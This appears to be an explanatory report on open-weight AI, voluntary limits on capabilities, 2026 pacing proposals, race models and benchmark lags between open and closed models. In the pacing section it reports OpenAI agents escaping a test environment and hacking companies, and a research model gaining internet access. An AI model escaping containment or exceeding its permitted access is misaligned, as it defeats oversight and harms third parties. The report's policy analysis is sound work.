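# Open-weight AI and the limits of voluntary restrictions on AI capabilities

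## The argument and its terms

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The leading AI companies mostly keep their best models closed, and some also promise to limit what they build or whom they let use it. Most such risk management remains voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. In 2026 leading developers also proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. These promises don't bind other developers, who can build similar systems and publish the weights. People disagree about how much a few companies can achieve through restraint when others can do this.

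A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts the next word. It contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means running the model on a large body of text, measuring the error in each prediction, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. Training is expensive, but the resulting weights are stored in a file that can be copied at almost no cost.

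The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, lists what this arrangement lets the developer do: detect and disrupt misuse, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, choose its users, and withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up all of these abilities. Users gain a model that they can run privately, adapt to their own purposes and rely on not to change, and some safety research is possible only with the weights.

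People often call such models "open source", usually inaccurately. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) reserves the term for systems that anyone is free to use, study, modify and share for any purpose, and that come with the complete training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most frontier models called open source are released without the training code and data, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. Releasing the weights lets anyone use and alter a finished model, while releasing the code and data also helps rivals build new ones.

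### What a developer can hold back

A voluntary restriction can apply at several points in the life of a model.

- Training: the developer does not build a model above some level of capability, or builds it more slowly.
- Internal use: the developer builds the model but limits what its own staff do with it, for instance whether they may use it for AI research.
- Release: the developer offers the public no service, or offers a service but no weights.
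- Access by selected customers: the developer admits chosen companies or researchers, usually under contract.

These limits fail in different ways. If the leading developers never train a model, outsiders have nothing to steal or imitate and must reach the capability on their own. Once a model exists, it can leak, which gives outsiders the capability without having to build it. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

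But a limit on training also has a drawback for defenders. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before everyone has the same capability. If nobody inside the agreement trains the model, those defenders get no early access to it.

### The argument in five steps

The case against relying on voluntary restrictions runs as follows.

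1. A voluntary restriction binds only the developers who accept it.
2. Some developers outside it can reach the restricted capability, if later.
3. At least one of them will publish the weights of a model that has it.
4. Nobody can recall published weights.
5. So the restriction delays the day when anyone can have the capability, but does not prevent it.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 4 is an empirical claim, but hardly anyone disputes it. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risks after release as irreversible.

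The dispute is over whether outsiders can reach the capability and whether one of them will publish it. Present evidence favours the argument on the first question: Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running tracker, puts outsiders' average lag behind the leaders since January 2026 at about four months. But the leaders are still advancing, and outsiders learn from their models and papers, so this lag does not show how fast outsiders would advance if the leaders stopped.

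The classic argument for expecting some developer to go ahead despite the risks comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. If making an advanced system safe takes, say, six months of extra work after everything else is finished, a team that does the work may lose its lead in a close race to a less careful one. Bostrom argued that if there are enough near-frontier competitors, we should expect at least one to proceed without adequate safeguards. He was writing about the race to superintelligence, and by openness he meant mainly the free publication of code and research. He also counted it as a benefit that openness makes a small group less likely to capture the future.

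The same reasoning applies to publication. If each of *n* capable outsiders publishes with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10 per cent, that chance is 88 per cent for twenty outsiders and 41 per cent for five. Real developers do not decide independently, because they watch one another and those in one country live under the same laws. A single rule or a change of mood can therefore affect many of their decisions at once. *n* also shrinks as the cost of training rises, so premises 2 and 3 are partly linked.

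Even if every premise holds, the five steps show only that restraint gains limited time. Some people draw the stronger conclusion that restraint is futile, which requires the further premise that the time gained is worthless or that the downsides of restraint outweigh the value of that time.

How long a voluntary restriction delays a capability depends on whether one counts from its first appearance or from the release of open weights. Suppose the leading developers could offer some capability in January, with outsiders four months behind. Without a restriction, customers of closed services have the capability in January and everyone has the weights in May. If the leaders refrain from training, the capability first appears in May, or later if the outsiders had been relying on the leaders' work. The restriction therefore delays the first appearance by at least four months, but it delays the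 open weights only to the extent that the outsiders depended on the leaders.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is the first clear case of this. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, the dataset and the training code for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse or to impersonate others. It published only a small version, less than a tenth of the size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI conceded from the start that some researchers could reproduce and publish the results. It claimed only the weak conclusion, since it expected only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

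OpenAI then released the model in stages, with a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, while four research organisations studied misuse, detection and bias under partnership agreements. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later described the policy as an attempt to allow time for testing, for preparing against misuse and for society to adapt. OpenAI restricted release and access after it had trained the model, and it set no public limit on its own use of the model.

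In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a replication of GPT-2, trained on chips that Google lent free of charge. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimated that the project had taken about 200 hours of work and €600–800 in cloud services. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone offered a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. The copy also turned out to be poor, which shows that matching a model's size and hardware does not guarantee matching its capability. On one standard text collection, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 43.79, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2, although Leahy had used at least as much hardware. In *Addendum*, which describes the tests, Leahy attributes the result to differences in the training setup.

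Other groups also held back. By 20 August OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience in language modelling, published one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reported perplexities similar to the original's on most datasets and estimated the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again supplied. Material that the cautious developers had published made the replication easier. The team adapted code from GROVER, a similar model whose makers were withholding its largest version, and used the text encoder that OpenAI had released with the small GPT-2 models.

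OpenAI released the full model in November, nine months after announcing it and about three months after the Brown students released their version. Among other reasons, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate such models without any release. By then, OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), had concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy for a model whose design and smaller versions were public.

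The restriction therefore provided about six months before an outsider published a comparable model. Restraint spread well beyond OpenAI to people who had promised nothing, but one team was still enough to end it by publishing. The case is a poor test of how useful the delay was, because the feared harm did not visibly occur. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later compared such forecasts to bets on financial markets, where one can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right (essay quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

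The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run used 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. This is close to the Brown figure and supports the reported cost. Both figures are rental prices for a training run and exclude salaries. In January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, roughly one six-hundredth of the cost seven years earlier.

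Frontier models, by contrast, have become far more expensive to train. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, over two thousand times as much as GPT-2. No pair of students can repeat that on borrowed chips. Those who can are mostly large companies, which investors, chip suppliers and governments can pressure. GPT-2 shows that outsiders will catch up when doing so costs tens of thousands of dollars. Whether they can at today's prices needs separate evidence. Even in 2019, both student projects depended on help that Google could have refused.

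### From 2022 to the Google memo

In 2022 the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bleaker version of the argument. He argued that if every powerful actor refrained from building a lethally dangerous system, weaker actors would still become able to build one later, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. In this version, a single outsider could build the system in private without anyone publishing a model, so a rule against releasing weights would not solve the problem. Yudkowsky still saw value in delay, because researchers had to solve the safety problem before a deadline, and joint restraint would move that deadline back.

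The dispute reached a wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. To address the objection that some developers would not stop, the institute called for a verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Critics still raised the objection, including Bill Gates, who told Reuters that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the challenges and wondered whether every country would agree to stop.

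A memo circulating inside Google that April went further. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it. Sernau's argument started from LLaMA, a language model that Meta had launched on 24 February without making the weights public. The weights leaked within about a week. By mid-March enthusiasts were running the model on a laptop and fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) within hours on a single graphics card. Sernau wrote that Google's and OpenAI's tight control over their own models was therefore "a fiction", since anyone with unsanctioned purposes could pick a free model instead.

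This is the strong conclusion in its plainest form, but the evidence for it was weaker than its tone suggested. Much of the progress that Sernau described came from outsiders making cheap changes to a leaked model that Meta had paid to train, which is much easier than building a model. The claim that one of these variants had reached "parity" with Google's chatbot relied on GPT-4's grading of the answers, a method that Sernau called suspect in the memo. Sernau also expected open models to eclipse OpenAI's unless the company changed course. That had not happened by July 2026 in cyber capabilities, which AISI has tracked since 2023. The most capable models had consistently been closed, and open-weight models followed months behind.

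## What the leading developers have promised, and who is outside the promises

Between 2024 and 2026 the leading AI developers made many safety promises, but few of these limit what a company builds or how fast. The definite limits come from companies acting alone. The main publishers of open weights, most of them Chinese, have joined some of the looser agreements but adopted none of the limits.

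### Commitments before 2026

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This comes close to a limit on capabilities, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. The signatories include Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.AI), which have all published model weights.

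In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance in China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data, be more open about how their models work and fund safety research. The commitments include no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop.

Both pledges leave each developer to act on its own models. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme from 2023, would have developers act together. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause, and the others would hear of it and pause related work, until everyone met agreed safety thresholds. In the purely voluntary version, only public pressure would hold developers to this. No group of companies has adopted the scheme.

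### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Its signatories argue that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures in *Open letters about AI development*.

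The employees' open letter binds nobody, and its signatories spoke for themselves, not their employers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for the means to slow down if this ever becomes necessary. OpenAI, however, backed the letter as a company and said it hoped to develop such tools with the government, other labs and "the open-source community" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

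Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could have caused a catastrophe. The essay proposes three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives an outside team, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments and reports incidents.
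2. Democratic coordination: frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow anything. Amodei argues that a company's own reports are not enough, however long. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he writes in a passage quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank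 supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a broken promise at an AI company can report it, but the only penalty is damage to the company's reputation.

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Only Sam Altman of OpenAI added a commitment, saying that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). None of the three specified how fast development should go. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry had not agreed what to measure. A limit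 could apply to model capabilities, computing power, or the share of resources that goes into new systems. They also describe the science of verification as nascent.

The next agreement was broader but did not mention pace. On 29 September, President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page text. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider audits it, and a board committee receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day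 of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Parekh (2026) notes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented from the calls to slow down. He could still sign this text because its four requirements do not limit how fast a company builds, and they do not prevent it from publishing the weights of its models either.

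### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own slowdowns

Actual limits on speed came from individual companies. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic also announced steps it was taking without waiting for a law.

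Anthropic's main promise is to delay pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed.

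Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei calls this an experiment. The wait restricts internal use, where recursive self-improvement would happen, but it is short even compared with the six-week delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

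Outsiders can see when a developer postpones a release, but not when it postpones a training run. A reader, Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside would expose a sham. The embedded evaluators, who have since started work at Anthropic, can check this better than either reader if their access covers the schedule and the use of computing power.

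OpenAI's slowdowns followed accidents. Altman said that the July breach forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a further pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed after changing its controls. These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work at short notice, but they lasted days or weeks, and no rival had to stop as well.

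### Who is outside

The table shows which of six major open-weight developers have joined the three agreements that companies, rather than individuals, signed.

| Developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Chinese commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | No | Yes | No |
| Moonshot (China) | No | Unclear | No |
| Z.AI (China) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alibaba (China) | No | Yes | No |
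| Meta (US) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | No | No |

Most of these developers have made some safety commitment, but none of them is bound by Anthropic's delay and waiting period or by OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators. The Seoul text is the only one of the three that could require a developer to withhold a model, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have not signed it.

China's government has also stayed out of the promises. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute that response partly to fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy. Singer thinks the position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

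The American companies also disagree about open weights. Four days before the pacing letter, Microsoft organised another, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which 235 companies signed. According to Willison, it argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open ones let many more people find and repair weaknesses. Nvidia signed it, and OpenAI did later. Anthropic didn't sign. It replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A company can consistently support both pacing and open weights, since pacing concerns how fast the frontier advances and open weights concern who may hold the results. But OpenAI's support for both means we can infer little from a developer's support for pacing about whether it would keep a given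 capability out of published models.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some promises already allow for competitors who don't restrain themselves. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

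An open-weight release is an obvious trigger for this clause, since it comes without monitoring or account bans. Outside developers can therefore cause the developers that made the promises to loosen their own restrictions. OpenAI reasons that safeguards on one service prevent little harm once people can get the same capability elsewhere. This is plausible if the capability really is the same, but the company making that judgement would profit from looser rules. If several leading developers adopt such clauses, one careless release could weaken the safeguards at all of them.

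Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever other developers did. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it has a significant lead. The company has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The six-week delay in November thus went beyond what a company with close rivals had promised to do.

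Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. In the September essay, Amodei writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" US companies have over China, because a longer slowdown would put Chinese projects ahead. Amodei also hopes there for an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities, but by November put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On these figures, democracies alone cannot safely gain that time unless they also lengthen the lead, for instance through the chip export controls Amodei supports. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement.

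### When restraint pays for a leader

A small calculation shows why companies prefer conditional promises. Suppose a leading company considers holding back a capability for a year. It gains 2 units for each month in which nobody has the capability, because its safety work can catch up. It loses 1 unit a month in sales, plus 6 units once for idle staff and machines. If others reach the capability while the company is still waiting, it loses another 2 units a month as customers leave. The table gives the company's net result.

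| When others reach the capability | Leader waits the full year regardless | Leader resumes when others arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly, after 4 months | −26 | −2 |
| Slowly, after 10 months | −2 | +4 |
| Not within the year | +6 | +6 |

The numbers are invented, but many other numbers would give the same pattern. Here a conditional promise is worthwhile if the other developers need more than six months to catch up, and an unconditional one only if they need more than ten and a half. That time depends heavily on who the other developers are. If Anthropic stops alone, the next to catch up is another American company, which Amodei thinks is rarely more than a few months behind. If all the American leaders stop together, the next is Chinese, and each leader moves from the first row towards the second. If Epoch AI's four-month average for open-weight models is the better guide, even a joint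 stop leaves them near the first row.

Two things could make restraint less of a disadvantage for the leading developers. Outsiders who learn from the leaders' models will reach the same capabilities later if the leaders hold back. Slowing down may also have commercial advantages. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that pacing would be strategically useful to the leading companies, even if they are sincere about it, because it would give them time to deal with the backlog that rapid advances have left.

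The table also includes only the leader's gains. Most of the benefit of a safer year goes to other people, so a slowdown can be worthwhile for society even if it loses the company money. When several leaders face this choice, each may do best by continuing at full speed, regardless of what the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Axios compares the labs' position to this problem, known as the prisoner's dilemma.

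*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a harsher version, in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

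Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then the same amount. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* is above Δ/*e*, so a leader that wants to stay ahead can choose a safety level no higher than Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.5 and runs a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If *e* falls to 0.5, the same lead allows full safety.

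This is Amodei's point about the American lead in mathematical form, and the paper adds that a given lead allows less caution when the teams are more hostile to one another. It also finds that more teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that knowledge of one another's capabilities does too. That last result is a reason to have evaluators check safety practices without announcing who is ahead. It is not an argument against verification itself, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements.

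The race model only partly fits open-weight AI. It ends when the first team finishes, but a careful winner does not stop someone else from publishing the same capability four months later. On the other hand, a developer that comes second can still sell its AI model, so the pressure to cut back on safety is weaker than in a race for a single prize.

### Whether good practice spreads

The arguments so far consider only whether outsiders will catch up with the leaders, but Amodei argues in the November essay that outsiders also copy the leaders' safety practices. In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", other companies adopt published safety methods, and competition for staff and customers pushes them to match good practice. For example, Amodei says that new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then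 become much more interested in it.

Events in autumn 2026 offer some support for the idea that one developer's commitments encourage others. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September, OpenAI followed within hours, and by the end of the month six companies had signed an accord calling for independent outside audits. Political pressure after the July breach probably contributed too. The risk framework that Z.AI, an open-weight developer, produced with Concordia AI shows that interest in such practices extends beyond the closed American companies.

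Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic's lead induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its caution, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, so a company can set a good example without being first. Lifland would set a different example by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resuming only if negotiations fail.

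Open-weight developers can copy only the safeguards that do not depend on keeping the weights private. For example, they can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test it before release and postpone publication if it fails.

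## How far open-weight models trail the best closed models

Whether restraint is worthwhile depends on how long outsiders take to catch up, and estimates of that time range from a few weeks to about ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. On public tests of general ability, the best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly trailed the best released closed models by about three to six months. The lag is longer on tests that developers cannot practise for, and longer still if it is measured from when closed models were built rather than when customers could use them.

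### How to measure a lag

The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a given score on a test and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached certain scores on several tests in September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached them 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

Two models rarely score exactly the same, because each developer releases a new one only every few weeks or months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes three ways to handle this. The first compares the open-weight model with the closed model that scores just above it, which understates the lag. The second uses the closed model that scores just below it, which overstates the lag. The third draws a smooth trend line through each group's releases and measures the time between the lines. This method depends less on single releases,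 but it hides sudden jumps.

The result also depends on when the lag is measured, since it grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag was 93 days. Moonshot had already offered the model as a closed service in October, when Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked it fourth of 215 models. Counting from the October release would shorten the lag, but nobody could download the weights then.

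All these figures measure how long ago the best closed models were at the level open-weight models have reached now. A limit on capabilities raises the question of how long open-weight models will take to reach the closed models' present level, which can only be forecast until they get there. The two periods differ when the two groups improve at different rates. Suppose the best closed models are 8 points ahead on some scale and gain 16 points a year, while open-weight models gain 12. The closed models passed the open-weight models' present score six months ago, but open-weight models will need eight months to reach the closed models' present score. If open-weight models speed up to 24 points a year, they will need only four months.

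### Epoch's index and a worked example

A single test covers only a small part of what a model can do, and it stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index gives each model one number for its capability, *C*. Each test has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score on a test is

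1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 has 130 points and GPT-5 from August 2025 has 150.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. A May 2026 estimate covering 1 January to 28 May put the lag at four months, or 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

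For each day of that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge this, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its test scores and recalculated the index for each sample. It used a generous rule, counting the open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. On average, then, open-weight models had plausibly matched closed models that were four months old and probably matched those that were six months old.

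These estimates are uncertain. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, has a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The table compares it with leading closed models released earlier.

| Closed model | Release | ECI score | Interval | Days before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 | 256 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | 146.9–157.7 | 195 |
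| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 | 153 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 150.9–161.2 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 152.4–163.1 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1–165.4 | 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6, which gives a lag of 153 days, or five months. But GPT-5 had come within 1.6 points of Kimi K2.6's score in August, and if GPT-5's score slightly understates its capability, the lag was more than eight months. The lag could also be much shorter, because Kimi K2.6's interval overlaps with that of GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out only 46 days before it.

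However, overlapping intervals make the gap between models look less certain than it is. Every interval here extends two to three times as far above the estimate as below it, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is common to all the models, so if one score is too low, the others probably are too. Epoch compares the models within each recalculation, so errors that affect two models equally cancel out.

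Scores also change as Epoch adds results. Kimi K2, from July 2025, scored 134.8 in Epoch's October table and 140.6 in its May table. That difference equals about five months of progress at the rate the highest closed-model score rose between November 2025 and April 2026. Estimates from the week of a release are therefore less reliable than later ones.

### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public test. If a developer trains a model on similar tasks, or fails to remove the questions from the training data, the model's score rises by more than its general ability. Private tests are harder to prepare for because the testers keep the questions secret.

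In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks (standard tests), open-weight models trailed closed models by 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. The analysts divided the scores on most tests into steps of five percentage points. Each time an open-weight model first crossed a step, they counted the months since a closed model had first done so, which gave about 110 usable crossings. They discarded a crossing if the testers had probably missed an earlier model that would have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of these judgements, and the human analysts overruled some of them.

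The private figure may be somewhat too high, for three reasons:

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run the models through other hosting companies. Faults in a host's setup can lower the scores.
- OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a private set of hard mathematics problems, and closed services have processed questions from another private test, ARC-AGI. Both could have raised the closed models' scores.
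- Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model has more chances of crossing a step early by luck.

People's experience with the models also suggests that public tests overstate how capable open models are relative to closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software around Fable and largely to the limits of benchmarks. Epoch also warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

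Even private tests may understate how far open-weight models trail in ordinary work. Both open and closed developers train on tasks that are easy to check automatically, and such tasks also make convenient tests. The large closed developers have more paying customers, so they learn more about where their models fail in practice. This is plausible, but there is much less data on ordinary work than on benchmarks.

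### Kimi K3 and the models of late 2026

The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States to "weeks". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. The newsletter Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* estimated the new gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine.

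Different measures of the same model can support nearly all of these claims. The table combines calculations by scaling01 and Raschka. The trend lines compare Chinese with American models rather than open with closed ones, but the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight.

| Measure | Lag in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest closed models | 1.2–1.6 months |
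| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights came out | 3.1 months |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest closed models | 4.4–5.3 months |
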